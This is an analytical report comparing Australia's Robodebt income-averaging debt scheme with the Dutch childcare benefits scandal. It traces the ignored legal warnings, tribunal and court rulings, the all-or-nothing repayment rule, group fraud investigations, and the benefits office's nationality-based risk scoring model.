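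The inquiries interpret the Ombudsman's April 2017 report differently. The corruption investigators understood it as a determination that the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission considered that the Ombudsman had avoided the question, and that the statement that the scheme was lawful came from Pratt's letter, which the office printed as an appendix. Few readers would have noticed that the assurance was Pratt's and not the Ombudsman's. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that the Ombudsman's staff had drafted a passage about legality and left it out. The Royal Commission said the Ombudsman's report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and that the investigation "did more harm than good".

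Ministers and officials cited the report for the next two years. Tudge used it to deflect criticism of averaging, although he knew it had not settled the matter. His successor, Michael Keenan, received a summary of it in his first briefings in January 2018, along with an assurance that the legal basis was "sound". Keenan told the Royal Commission he had relied on the report. In June 2018, he wrote "We can go harder with this measure" when he approved a plan to stop some people with debts from leaving the country.

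### The PwC report

At the end of January 2017 Campbell asked the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) for help with the scheme's operation. Its staff worked for Human Services from February to the first week of June and almost finished a report on the deficiencies they had found. They understood the report to be part of the work the department had hired them to do, but the department never took delivery of it.

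The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had decided this herself because the report would have damaged the department's reputation and her own. Nobody recorded the decision or the reasons for it, so the conclusion about her motive is an inference. The corruption investigators also examined the PwC engagement before they cleared her of corrupt conduct.

The department had done something similar in 2015. After that year's pilot, staff drafted a brief for Campbell on the results, which showed that most people would not answer the letters. In November, they learned that Mark Withnell, the general manager, had said the brief would not be going to her. The Royal Commission could not tell whether Campbell had heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or whether her staff were afraid to give her bad news.

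### The tribunal decisions

People who disputed a debt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review it. At the first tier, members heard cases in private with only the applicant present, and the tribunal did not publish the results. At the second tier, both sides took part and the tribunal usually published the results.

First-tier members questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions from 2016 to 2022 and accepted it in around 114, according to Kyrou (2024) in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Some of the 431 date from after the scheme ended, so the department had fewer warnings than that by 2019. Some members called the debts unlawful, while others said only that they were not satisfied with the calculation. The decisions that accepted averaging are weaker evidence for the department than they look, because the members who made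 them had not considered the relevant legal provisions, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

Terry Carney made the most important decision on 8 March 2017, during the Ombudsman's investigation. Before deciding, he ordered Human Services to make submissions on specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He directed the department to recalculate the debt from the person's fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain. He ruled against the scheme four more times that year.

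Human Services could have appealed to the second tier, and Carney told the Royal Commission that it normally did so quickly when a major policy was at stake. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that the department never appealed a ruling that a robodebt had no legal basis. Its lawyers reviewed Carney's March decision and concluded that he had made no error of law.

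That is a proper reason not to appeal. But if Carney was right, every other debt based on the same method was also in doubt, and the department should have stopped raising such debts. The Royal Commission found that the department carried out the tribunal's decisions only as far as was convenient and disregarded what they meant for the whole scheme. The department considered itself entitled to keep averaging because not every tribunal member rejected the method. It also did not tell other members about the ruling or its decision not to appeal, although the government's litigation rules obliged it to help the tribunal reach correct decisions.

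Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the appeals branch, admitted in her 2023 testimony that she had never read the March ruling (*Official never read key robodebt ruling*, The New Daily, 2023). But her branch prepared summaries of the tribunal cases, and she sent them to Musolino in April and May 2017. The May version recorded that there were no grounds for appeal. Neither of them took the matter further, and Kyrou notes that the head of the department was not told.

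In May 2018 a government lawyer reviewing another adverse decision recommended against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. Social Services discontinued an appeal in that case. This 2018 document does not prove that anybody had the same motive in March 2017, when the stated reason for not appealing was that Carney had made no mistake.

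The rules of appeal suited the department whatever its motive. A recipient who won at the first tier had little reason to go further, since the tribunal had set the department's decision aside. Only the department had an interest in appealing a case like Carney's, and it risked losing in public. When Justice Murphy approved the first class action settlement in 2021, he said the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now quotes that passage to public servants.

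In September 2017, after almost 40 years on the tribunal, Carney learned that the government would not renew his appointment. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to conclude that this was an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Carney told The Canberra Times that he was pleased in retrospect, because the decision freed him to criticise the scheme in public several months sooner.

### The legal advice of 2018

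Peter Hanks, a prominent barrister, had already said publicly, at a conference of administrative lawyers in Canberra on 20 July 2017, that the legislation did not permit the scheme's calculations. Lawyers from both departments were in the audience. One of them emailed a running summary to Musolino, who sent her own version to Campbell at 8:41 that evening. Greggery, the senior barrister who assisted the Royal Commission, said in the speech *Justice for Robodebt* (2023) that Musolino dismissed Hanks's points. Campbell did nothing further. Porter and Tudge both said later that someone should have brought Hanks's paper to a minister's attention.

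In September 2017 Campbell became head of Social Services, the department responsible for the law. Renée Leon, who had played no part in designing the scheme, replaced her at Human Services. After reading about another of Carney's decisions in early 2018, Leon wrote to Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino said the department had not. Leon testified that she later asked more than once whether the program was lawful, and that Musolino assured her it was, because a decision-maker could rely on the best evidence available. But the best available evidence may still be too weak to prove a debt, and the Royal Commission rejected Musolino's reasoning.

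Carney published an article on the scheme in April 2018. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017, but her superiors had refused her request to get outside legal advice. A more senior official, Allyson Essex, approved it in July 2018. On 14 August, the law firm Clayton Utz emailed the department draft advice that the law did not allow the scheme's use of averaging.

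The draft should have gone to Campbell and to the minister for social services. If the department doubted the advice, it could have asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September Essex agreed that staff should write a briefing for the minister, but nobody sent one. Essex said that she had discussed the advice with two senior colleagues. Both denied it, and the Royal Commission believed them. Lumley compiled a folder with all the legal advice on the scheme and a chronology, and in December she asked again what was happening. Social Services paid the firm's bill but never had the advice finalised.

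The Royal Commission thought that Essex may have realised how awkward the advice would be for Campbell, who had run Human Services when the scheme began, and put off dealing with it until she left the department. This explanation is partly a guess, but leaving unwelcome advice in draft was common in both departments. A draft had no deadline, and nobody was clearly responsible for it once the person who requested it had moved on. The Royal Commission recommended that departments either finalise a draft within three months or record why they had not. The scheme continued for 15 months after Clayton Utz sent its email.

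### The court cases of 2019

On 4 February 2019, Madeleine Masterton, a university student, asked the Federal Court to declare that the department had no lawful basis for her debt. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, helped her apply. Her barrister was Hanks, whose 2017 paper had developed from advice he wrote for Victoria Legal Aid.

Five days later Human Services recalculated her debt. The department had counted some of her income twice, and correcting this left about A$700, which it then reduced to zero. Its lawyers argued that she no longer had a debt for the court to rule on. According to an answer in Parliament reproduced in Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, the government reduced the debts of 76 other people to zero after they "took them to court". The figure comes from a political opponent of the government that ran the scheme. It probably includes people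 who went to the tribunal's second tier, since Greggery says none of the tribunal cases had reached the Federal Court.

The Ombudsman had meanwhile been checking whether Human Services had carried out the 2017 recommendations. In February 2019 he sent Leon a draft report with a section on whether the scheme was legal. On 8 March she replied that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that publishing the section might influence the Masterton case. He removed the section five days later. The Royal Commission found that Leon had no proper basis for either claim and was trying to avoid public scrutiny.

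On 27 March the Australian Government Solicitor said in draft advice that Masterton had "good prospects of succeeding". It also recommended getting an opinion from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, before deciding what to do about the scheme. Leon received the draft that day. Two days later the Ombudsman sent her an advance copy of his final report, and she did not correct what she had told him.

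Human Services took another five months to brief the Solicitor-General. During that time, on 6 June, Deanna Amato filed a second case with Victoria Legal Aid's help. The government again tried to avoid a ruling on averaging, but the facts of her case did not allow it to recalculate her debt to zero. The Royal Commission found that Stuart Robert, the new minister, learned of the Masterton advice on 4 July, though officials did not give him a copy. He kept defending the scheme in interviews and cited accuracy figures that he knew could not be right. He said that ministers had to support Cabinet's decisions. The Royal Commission replied that this did not require them to make false statements of fact.

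On 24 September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that the scheme's use of averaging was unlawful. On 11 October another barrister told the department that it had no arguable defence against Amato. Leon did not tell Robert about the Solicitor-General's opinion until 29 October, and Social Services received it only on 7 November. The Royal Commission did not think Leon had acted in bad faith. It suggested she may have hesitated because officials in both departments had long been reluctant to pass on bad news.

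Robert told Leon on 8 November to stop using the tax data to raise debts. She said she advised him to apologise and admit the error, and that he answered, "We absolutely will not be doing that, we will double down." The Royal Commission thought he probably said "double down", but took him to mean that the government would look for other ways to recover debts. On 19 November Robert announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The class action began the same day. The government conceded Amato's case shortly before the hearing, and on 27 November the Federal Court declared by consent that the demand for her alleged debt was not valid.

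The scheme had failed financially too. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion and achieved about A$406 million. Running the scheme and winding it up cost about A$971 million.

### Why litigation worked, and why it took until 2019

In the earlier episodes, Human Services or Social Services could decide whether anyone answered the legal question. They controlled what the Ombudsman saw first, and Human Services chose whether to accept the consultants' report and whether to appeal against Carney's decisions. Once Amato had a debt the government could not cancel by recalculating it, her barrister could put the question to a judge, and the government had to defend averaging in open court or concede. A Federal Court ruling would have been public, and the department could not have treated it as one tribunal member's opinion.

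No judge ever ruled on averaging after a contested hearing in these cases. The Solicitor-General's opinion stopped the scheme. The departments could have requested that opinion at any time since 2014, but did so only because they faced a case they expected to lose. Greggery presents the end of the scheme as the courts protecting vulnerable people after everything else had failed. That is fair, but this protection depended on Amato's debt lacking the kind of mistake that had allowed Human Services to wipe out Masterton's.

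The obstacles recipients faced help explain the delay. A Federal Court case was not worth the cost for someone with a debt of a few thousand dollars, and the notices did not explain the calculation, so most people could not know that they had a legal argument. These obstacles were smaller at the tribunal, but a win there ended the dispute. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Centrelink sometimes refused even to review a debt unless the person supplied payslips or bank statements.

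A test case needed a legal service willing to pay for it and a client willing to challenge the government. Masterton told the Royal Commission how uncertain she had felt about mounting such a challenge. When the department cancelled a litigant's debt, it gave that person what they needed but left the legal service without a test case.

### Harm to recipients

People who received these debts told the Royal Commission they felt vilified and worn down. Some had to choose between buying food and making a repayment. Others said the stress had led them to consider suicide. Ministers' public statements made this worse because they seldom distinguished fraud, which was rare, from the ordinary overpayments that occur when people's pay varies. Staff suffered as well. One former Centrelink worker, who had since been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, described taking calls from people who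 were attempting suicide.

The department relied on markers in people's files to protect those who were vulnerable. But at times only people with a current marker were entitled to help from a member of staff, even if they had older ones. Officials had also decided that some markers, including those for newly released prisoners and people with heavy caring duties, were not relevant to debt reviews.

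The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide, one in January 2017 and the other in 2019, after Centrelink had raised debts against them. It knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter sent under the scheme in 2017, and it was confident that there had been more. No reliable count exists. The agency that replaced Human Services could not supply one, and the Royal Commission accepted that it would be hard to gather. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a total would require a judgement about each person's life that the records cannot support.

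The deaths were also warnings to people who could have acted. Human Services had known since September 2015 that the man who died in January 2017 had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, but had not put the appropriate marker on his file. The Royal Commission found that Campbell and her deputy, Malisa Golightly, were mainly concerned with distancing his death from the scheme. Tudge asked for an investigation, but officials looked only at whether staff had followed procedure. By July 2017 he knew of at least two deaths in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor. He did not order a full review of averaging or consider whether the scheme was doing too much harm to continue.

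## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: the repayment rule, the fraud investigations and the risk model

### A benefit paid in advance

Since 2005 the Dutch government has paid parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. It pays the benefit as an advance based on the parents' own estimate of their income for the year, and the tax authority later corrects the amount. Parents have to pay the part of the bill that the benefit does not cover, called the own contribution.

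In November 2020 a committee of the Dutch lower house questioned ministers and senior officials under oath about what had gone wrong. Its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented injustice"), examined how the benefits act was drafted. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, had recommended a hardship clause so that the tax authority could depart from the standard rules in distressing or unforeseen cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the benefits office, a division of the tax authority, would have to work like a machine to handle so many payments, and that exceptions would get in the way. Members of parliament considered adding the clause themselves, but passed the act without it.

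The design put most of the financial risk on parents, as van Nispen (2024) said when presenting the findings of a later parliamentary inquiry he had chaired. Until 2011 the benefits office had an inadequate computer system and could check claims only after paying them, sometimes up to five years later. A parent who misunderstood the rules could therefore repeat a mistake for years before anyone pointed it out.

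### The all-or-nothing rule

Suppose a year of childcare costs €15,000. The benefit covers €13,500, and the parent's own contribution is €1,500. The parent pays only €1,000, so €500 is left unpaid.

A parent like this could not show that they had paid the full costs, so the tax authority set the whole year's benefit to zero and reclaimed €13,500. It could have reclaimed only the missing €500, or reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs the parent had paid. With a proportional reduction, the parent would have owed €450, because the benefit in this example is 90% of the costs, and 90% of the €14,500 paid is €13,050.

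| Approach | Benefit the parent keeps | Amount reclaimed |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | €0 | €13,500 |
| Reclaim only the unpaid contribution | €13,000 | €500 |
| Reduce the benefit in proportion | €13,050 | €450 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the debt is 27 times the shortfall, and the parent no longer has the money because it went to the childcare provider. The benefit also depends on income, so a parent whose benefit covers 90% of the costs probably earns little.

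Some providers advertised free childcare. In 2013, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, which set the policy for this benefit, noted that parents using these providers did not realise that free childcare was against the rules. Paperwork errors could have the same effect as a missed payment. According to the Tweede Kamer committee, the smallest administrative shortcoming was enough to cost a parent a whole year's benefit.

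The legal basis for this was weak. Article 26 of the benefits act requires a parent to repay the full amount to be recovered, but it does not specify how to calculate that amount when the parent has paid nearly all the costs. Van Nispen blamed the legislature for leaving the article unclear. The tax authority took cases to court to get its strict reading confirmed. The judicial division of the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld that reading for years before changing its position in October 2019.

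Parliament had rejected a hardship clause, so the court had some reason to think that parliament wanted no exceptions. But a hardship clause would have let officials depart from the rules, and the dispute was about what the rules required. The committee concluded that the law did not require the strict reading, and that the administrative courts had helped sustain it by explaining away general principles of good administration, such as proportionality.

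Dutch officials who applied the all-or-nothing rule before October 2019 could cite rulings of the highest court that supported it, whereas the officials behind Robodebt had legal advice and tribunal rulings against averaging.

### Group investigations

When the tax authority suspected fraud at a childcare provider, it could stop the benefits of all the parents who used that provider and then check those parents as a group. It was already doing this in the early years of the benefit. In the summer of 2013 it set up a team for such cases, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF). The team's official targets were "facilitators", people who organised large-scale benefit fraud. In childcare these were usually providers, or agencies that matched families with childminders.

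An investigation began with a tip from the municipal health service, the police or another part of the tax authority. The tip might be about inconsistent timesheets, incomplete contracts or a childminder looking after too many children. Staff then pulled the records of every applicant connected with the provider and summarised them in a short internal document called the quick scan. Colleagues discussed the scan at a fortnightly meeting and decided what to do next, relying mainly on their own experience because there was no fixed policy.

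In the harshest cases the benefits office stopped payments to the whole group, sometimes suddenly and mid-year, before examining any individual parent. It then demanded evidence and read the replies with suspicion. If anything was missing, the all-or-nothing rule applied. A tip about a provider is little evidence against the parents who use it, and some of them may have been deceived. Because payments had already stopped, parents had to clear themselves while short of money for childcare. In the best-known case, CAF 11, the office treated 232 families this way, and an official advisory committee later described the approach as institutionally biased.

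The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment used parents in a similar way. In late 2013 it started a project to push badly performing childminding agencies out of the market. One of its two methods was to have the tax authority stop the benefits of parents with faulty paperwork, to cut off the agencies' income. The project proposal called these parents "fraudulent parents". It also said that most agencies and parents had errors in their contracts or timesheets, so a paperwork fault could hardly have been a sign of fraud. The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, approved the project but testified that he had not realised it meant pursuing agencies through parents' wallets.

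### The label that blocked repayment plans

A parent who could not afford to repay a debt could normally ask for a repayment plan suited to their means. The tax authority refused such a plan if it thought the parent had caused the debt intentionally or through gross negligence. The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, which would be €562.50 a month in the example above. If the parent fell behind, the tax authority could seize a car or force the sale of a home.

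Two internal notes from the autumn of 2019 describe how staff used the label. They had rejected about two-thirds of requests for a personal repayment plan because of it, often without a second official reviewing the decision. A common reason was that the parent had reported late that the childcare had ended. According to the notes, staff often applied the label to the most vulnerable people, who had the largest debts and the lowest incomes.

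The label made existing debts much harder to cope with. The office had also stretched the idea of fraud to include reporting a change late, which is a very ordinary mistake.

### The alarm of 2013 and the savings target

In the spring of 2013 the Dutch media reported that a criminal gang had been bringing people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registering them at Dutch addresses and claiming rent and healthcare benefits in their names. The Bulgarians received some cash and went home. The office that paid these benefits also paid childcare benefits. It paid claims first and checked them later, which had made the fraud possible.

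Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax authority, visited the benefits office with its senior managers and told staff that they wanted to get tougher on fraud. He promised parliament more checks before payment and acknowledged that honest people might, for example, have to wait longer for their money. In June the cabinet set up a ministerial committee on fraud, chaired by Prime Minister Mark Rutte. By the end of the year the committee had softened its language and was distinguishing deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, but it had little influence on the benefits office, whose tougher approach was already well under way. Rutte later conceded that the committee's emphasis on toughness might have made staff feel they could overstep the limits.

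Funding arrangements added to this pressure. The 2010 coalition agreement had imposed large cuts on the tax authority. In 2013 the benefits office received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it saved the same amount every year by reducing wrongful benefit payments. Its managers used this target to guide the office's work until 2019. Weekers testified that he knew about the arrangement but not that managers were using it in this way.

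The all-or-nothing rule would have made such a target much easier to meet. To reach €25 million, the office would have needed about 1,850 parents like the one in the example if it could count the whole cancelled benefit, but 50,000 if it could count only the unpaid €500. The House of Representatives' later inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), describes these arrangements as a perverse incentive to look for more fraud, even where there was none.

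The tax authority was already stopping benefits group by group and reclaiming whole years of payments before the alarm of 2013. The alarm led to more staff for these harsh practices, a financial reason to continue them and strong political backing.

### How the risk classification model worked

The benefits office also began using the risk classification model in 2013, as part of the tougher approach. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) examined the model in its July 2020 report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. About 583,000 households were receiving the benefit when the report came out, far too many for staff to check each by hand.

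Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The training produced a scorecard that gave points for each of several dozen characteristics, including the number of children and the distance between the home and the childcare location. Every month the model used the scorecard to give each new application, and each change to an existing one, a score between 0 and 1. To get a high score, an application had to closely resemble the incorrect examples on several characteristics at once.

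The benefits office gave two accounts of what happened next. In one, staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores. In the other, they checked, in principle, every application that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that. Either way, staff could not see which characteristics had raised a score, so they did not know why the model had selected an application. They therefore had no specific concern to check and could not tell if a score was based on something irrelevant.

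A high score could delay payment while an employee reviewed the application and, usually, asked the parent for documents. If the employee approved it, the office paid the benefit and any arrears. The director of the benefits office said the purpose was to catch errors before payment and spare parents large repayments later. This was a sensible aim because the system paid benefits in advance.

The model classified applicants as either Dutch or not Dutch. Dutch citizens who also had another nationality counted as Dutch. Applicants without Dutch nationality got a higher score, even if they were entitled to the benefit. According to the director, not being Dutch could not produce a high score on its own.

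The tax authority said it had used this characteristic since 2013, but the surviving records confirm its use only from March 2016. It was removed from the scorecard in October 2018 because, according to the tax authority, it no longer helped to predict errors. The removal therefore appears to have been a technical update rather than a response to concern about discrimination.

### What the data protection authority found about nationality

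The benefits office used nationality in several ways, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged each separately. It asked whether the office needed the information for its public task. For the risk model and the fraud investigations, it also asked whether the office had treated some applicants worse than comparable applicants without a reasonable and objective justification.

| Use of nationality | Period | Lawful? | Discriminatory? |
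|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who was entitled to the benefit | Continuing in 2020 | Yes | Not found |
| Storing Dutch citizens' other nationalities | January 2014 to 2020 | No | Not found |
| Scoring applications in the risk model | At least March 2016 to October 2018 | No | Yes |
| Counting applications by nationality | From July 2013, end unknown | No | Yes |
| Searching records after a fraud tip | 2013 to 2019 | No | Yes |
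| Searching for all Ghanaian or all Bulgarian applicants | Early 2014 | No | Yes |

The office needed applicants' nationality to decide on entitlement, because foreign nationals qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, and the test for lawful residence partly depends on nationality. But it did not need a Dutch citizen's second nationality, which does not affect entitlement. In May 2018 its system still listed 1.4 million people with dual nationality. The tax authority could not say how many of them were Dutch citizens who had applied for childcare benefit.

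The model's use of Dutch nationality failed both tests because the office could have used a better check. Many foreign applicants were fully entitled to the benefit, so the office could instead have checked whether they had a valid residence permit or, if they came from another EU country, whether they had registered with a Dutch municipality. The data protection authority identified the disadvantage as a greater chance of a manual check, and it did not have to show that anyone had lost money as a result.

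The other discriminatory uses were searches that staff requested when looking for organised fraud. In July 2013 an official asked for a monthly overview of applications by nationality, to spot sudden increases. Staff later deleted nearly all the results, so nobody can establish how often the office ran this search. After a fraud tip, staff also retrieved the nationalities of the applicants involved, including second nationalities, because they thought a group sharing a nationality might point to organised abuse. Between May 2018 and February 2019 they ran 213 searches, all of which returned nationality because the standard form included it.

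In early 2014 the office ran two searches, each covering all childcare benefit applicants of one nationality. The first followed a tip about false tax deductions for 120 to 150 people, all filed from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The office then retrieved data on 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Its own quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The second covered 363 Bulgarian applicants, after two citizen numbers from an earlier fraud case had become active again. The data protection authority called both searches extremely improper.

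It found no evidence that nationality had ever helped a fraud investigation. It also found no sign in the minutes of the fortnightly meetings from March 2018 to April 2019 that nationality had influenced staff decisions. This is only limited reassurance, because the office kept no minutes before 2018, so none cover the CAF team's first years.

The data protection authority did not find racial discrimination proven, because it could not establish that the office had intended to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or should have foreseen that it would. It did not publish figures on how often people of different ethnic backgrounds were checked, so its report does not show how unequal the effects were. The Ministerie van Financiën (2021) accepted the report's conclusions. According to the trade publication Nextens, the tax authority was fined €2.75 million.

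### How much of the harm came from the algorithm?

In 2021, Amnesty International presented the risk model as central to the scandal. In its account, a self-learning algorithm used dual nationality as a risk factor and disproportionately targeted families with a migration background. Frimpong's *AI Debris* (2026) relies on this account, and Bouwmeester gives a similar one.

The surviving records do not support the claim that the model used dual nationality, since none of the eight scorecards that the data protection authority obtained included it. Staff did use it in searches they ran after fraud tips, which may explain the confusion. The wider argument does not depend on this detail, because the model did give foreign nationals higher scores, and parents selected for a check could lose a year's benefit over any fault the checker found.

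Still, the repayment rule and the group investigations probably did most of the financial damage. Both were in use before the model existed. The tax authority said it did not use the model to choose CAF cases, although investigators occasionally looked up the risk scores of parents already under suspicion. The model also examined new applications and changes, mostly before the money was paid out, when a parent who was refused would lose support but would not have to repay years of it.

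The number of manual checks supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. If staff received 100 applications a month, they checked about 3,100 in the 31 months for which the records confirm the use of nationality. Some of those applicants were Dutch, and some will have passed the check. If staff checked every application scoring above 0.8, the total could have been much higher.

The parents in CAF 11 would probably have lost their benefits even without the model, because the investigation started from suspicion of their provider. If there had been no all-or-nothing rule, a parent selected by the model who was €500 short would have owed about €500. This suggests that the rule accounts for much more of the debt than the model does. The discrimination is no less serious for that, since treating people as suspect because of their nationality is wrong even if they keep their benefit.

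The official inquiries cannot settle the question, partly because of what they were asked to investigate. The Tweede Kamer committee blamed the all-or-nothing rule, the group investigations and the label of intent or gross negligence, but its terms of reference excluded risk profiles and blacklists. The data protection authority looked only at nationality. The 2024 inquiry covered fraud policy across social security. According to the House of Representatives summary, it traced the suffering first to badly designed laws and concluded that sharing unsubstantiated risk scores had made it worse. That ordering fits the evidence on childcare benefit reasonably well.

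The number of victims harmed through each route is unknown. The data protection authority did not report how many parents lost their benefit after the model selected them, and neither the early estimate of victims nor the later count of recognised parents is broken down by how those people first came under suspicion. Even with complete files, it might not be possible to separate victims cleanly by route, because the routes overlapped. One parent could have had a high risk score, used a provider under investigation, lost a whole year's benefit over a missing payment and then been refused a repayment plan.

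## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: the warnings from 2010 on and how the practice ended

### The legal advice of 2009 and the Appelbloesem parents

The tax authority had reason to doubt the all-or-nothing rule from the start. In 2009 it was investigating several large childminding agencies, including De Appelbloesem, whose clients paid little or no contribution of their own. It asked the state advocate, the lawyer who represents the Dutch government, whether it could set these parents' benefit to zero. He advised reducing the benefit instead and assessing each parent individually. He thought setting it to zero was arguable, as long as parents could still show what they had paid. According to the Tweede Kamer committee, the benefits office adopted a stricter reading than either of these, without consulting a minister, and relied on the courts to confirm it.

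MPs took up the parents' case in November 2010. The House adopted a motion by Richard de Mos asking the government to recover the money from fraudulent agencies, not from parents who had acted in good faith. Henk Kamp, then Minister of Social Affairs, and Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, replied in a joint letter in January 2011 that parents were responsible for their own applications and could hold the agency liable. The agency, De Appelbloesem, had by then been bankrupt for six months, which Weekers later testified he had not known.

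On 2 October 2012 Peter Veld, the head of the tax authority, gave Weekers a more specific warning. He wrote that Appelbloesem parents might have to repay as much as a typical annual salary. His officials recommended sparing parents whose benefit for a year was already final. Weekers wanted to go further and collect only the contribution that parents had failed to pay. On 17 December he approved a plan to offer them those terms.

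Two days later the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled that the benefits office had been right to set one parent's benefit to zero, because the parent had not shown that all the costs had been paid. Weekers's officials now told him that the law required full repayment, and in February 2013 he agreed. He testified that he had not felt free to depart from the court's interpretation of the law.

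Lodewijk Asscher, who had succeeded Kamp, could propose a change in the law. On 25 February 2013 his officials told him that the rulings were hard on parents, who often had to repay large sums. But most of their note was about a loophole. The court had also indicated that a childminder could return a parent's contribution as a gift if they had agreed this in a contract. The officials advised Asscher to leave the law alone, and he did. He testified that he thought he was being asked whether to make the law stricter, and that he regretted not asking what was happening to the parents. The tax authority began collecting the Appelbloesem debts in June 2013.

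That August, Asscher's officials wrote that full repayment was a very heavy punishment for parents who had not known the rules. He responded by stressing the need for better information. According to *Overlooking the obvious?* (van der Heijden and Kuipers, 2026), officials at the tax authority and Social Affairs had concluded that the law only had to be explained better, not changed. Better information might have prevented some future mistakes, but it could not help parents already in debt. Several wrote to Asscher over the following months about demands ranging from about €8,000 to more than €30,000. He replied sympathetically that he could not intervene in individual cases.

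Veld's note is the safest point to measure from, because it clearly described the harm to a minister who could respond. The rule lasted seven years after the note and almost nine after De Mos's motion, but the motion was mainly about who should pay, not about how far the debts exceeded the mistakes.

### De Parel and the phone call that nobody made

In the summer of 2014 staff at the benefits office told their managers about parents who faced very large demands after failing to pay part of their contribution. Many of these parents had used another childcare provider, De Parel. On 2 September the managers decided that the office could award benefit proportionally in such cases. The Tweede Kamer committee could not establish what happened to that decision.

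In November Veld sent a note about De Parel to Eric Wiebes, who had replaced Weekers. It mentioned that tax officials had repeatedly told Social Affairs that the rule could cause parents serious financial problems. Wiebes wrote in the margin that an outsider would wonder why the office reclaimed the whole benefit and not just the missing contribution.

Even so, Wiebes did not find the note alarming. The tax authority had decided not to reopen benefits already final for the years up to 2012, and the note warned that people might criticise this as too lenient. He testified that he had taken this to be the main message. Senior tax officials told the committee that the rule had troubled them greatly, but they expressed little of this unease when they wrote to ministers.

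In December the tax authority proposed that, except in cases of fraud, parents who had not paid their contribution should receive a benefit based on the costs they had actually paid. Wiebes agreed to phone Asscher if Social Affairs refused. On 30 January 2015 the childcare director at Social Affairs said the ministry did not intend to change the law. According to van der Heijden and Kuipers, the ministries kept the rule to avoid giving the impression that childcare was free.

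Nobody told Wiebes about the refusal, so he never made the call. Asscher testified that his officials had never put the proposal to him. In July 2015 they told him that milder repayments were no longer a priority for Wiebes. Veld said he had never heard that Wiebes had changed his mind, and the committee could not find out where the claim had come from.

Social Affairs was concentrating on a new system in which the government would pay childcare providers directly. This might have spared parents large repayments in the future. But when Tjitske Siderius, a Socialist Party MP, asked in September 2014 what Asscher would do for parents already in trouble, he referred her to the finance ministry. Two years later, officials knew of 20,000 parents who could not pay off their debts from reclaimed childcare benefit in the normal way. Not all of these debts came from the all-or-nothing rule, since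 ordinary corrections to advance payments could also be large. The government dropped the direct-payment system in April 2018.

Wiebes came close to reopening the question in January 2016. He wrote that he still thought it reasonable to collect only the contribution, even if this was against the law. MPs and others outside the tax authority had made him suspicious, so he asked the staff handling De Parel to brief him. They described so much misconduct by parents that he left the meeting reassured. According to slides they probably showed him, 87% of De Parel parents had no right to benefit, even after the office had considered the parents' objections. The figure was poor evidence of misconduct, because under the all-or-nothing rule even a parent with a small shortfall had no right to benefit.

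### The CAF 11 parents, the Ombudsman and Sandra Palmen

The next warning came from CAF 11, the group investigation of parents who used the childminding agency Dadim. On 10 April 2014 the benefits office decided to stop payments to about 302 parents. Investigators did not inspect the agency's books until late May. After consulting public prosecutors and the tax authority's criminal investigators, they concluded there was no fraud at the agency, but the office kept pursuing the parents.

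Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of them, complained to the tax authority and asked the National Ombudsman for help. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, sent her back to the tax authority's complaints department in March 2016. When she made no progress there, he opened an investigation in November.

The managers of the benefits office then asked Sandra Palmen, their new senior legal adviser, to look into CAF 11. On 8 March 2017, while she was doing so, the Council of State ruled in favour of a CAF 11 parent. It found that the office had stopped the payments without taking enough care and had broken the rules for suspending them.

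In a memo sent on 13 March, Palmen called the office's conduct reprehensible. It had stopped payments on the wrong legal basis, left objections unanswered for two years and repeatedly asked parents for the same documents. She recommended upholding González Pérez's complaint and offering compensation, possibly through a settlement. She also urged the managers to reconsider the office's procedures, and asked how it could have investigated parents without any working instructions. Her advice was therefore also relevant to parents outside CAF 11.

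The managers discussed the memo the next day, but only to decide how to handle it. Gerard Blankestijn, the director of the benefits office, testified that they took a different view of the court's ruling. They chose to examine the parents one by one, against Palmen's advice. González Pérez came to two meetings that spring expecting a settlement, but staff asked her for more documents. She broke off the talks to wait for the Ombudsman. Palmen had little power to press the matter because legal advisers at the benefits office were less independent than those elsewhere in the tax authority.

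The Ombudsman published his report on 9 August 2017. Its title translates as "No power play but fair play". He found that the tax authority had been disproportionately harsh on the 232 families and had left them in serious financial trouble and long uncertainty. He recommended apologies and compensation.

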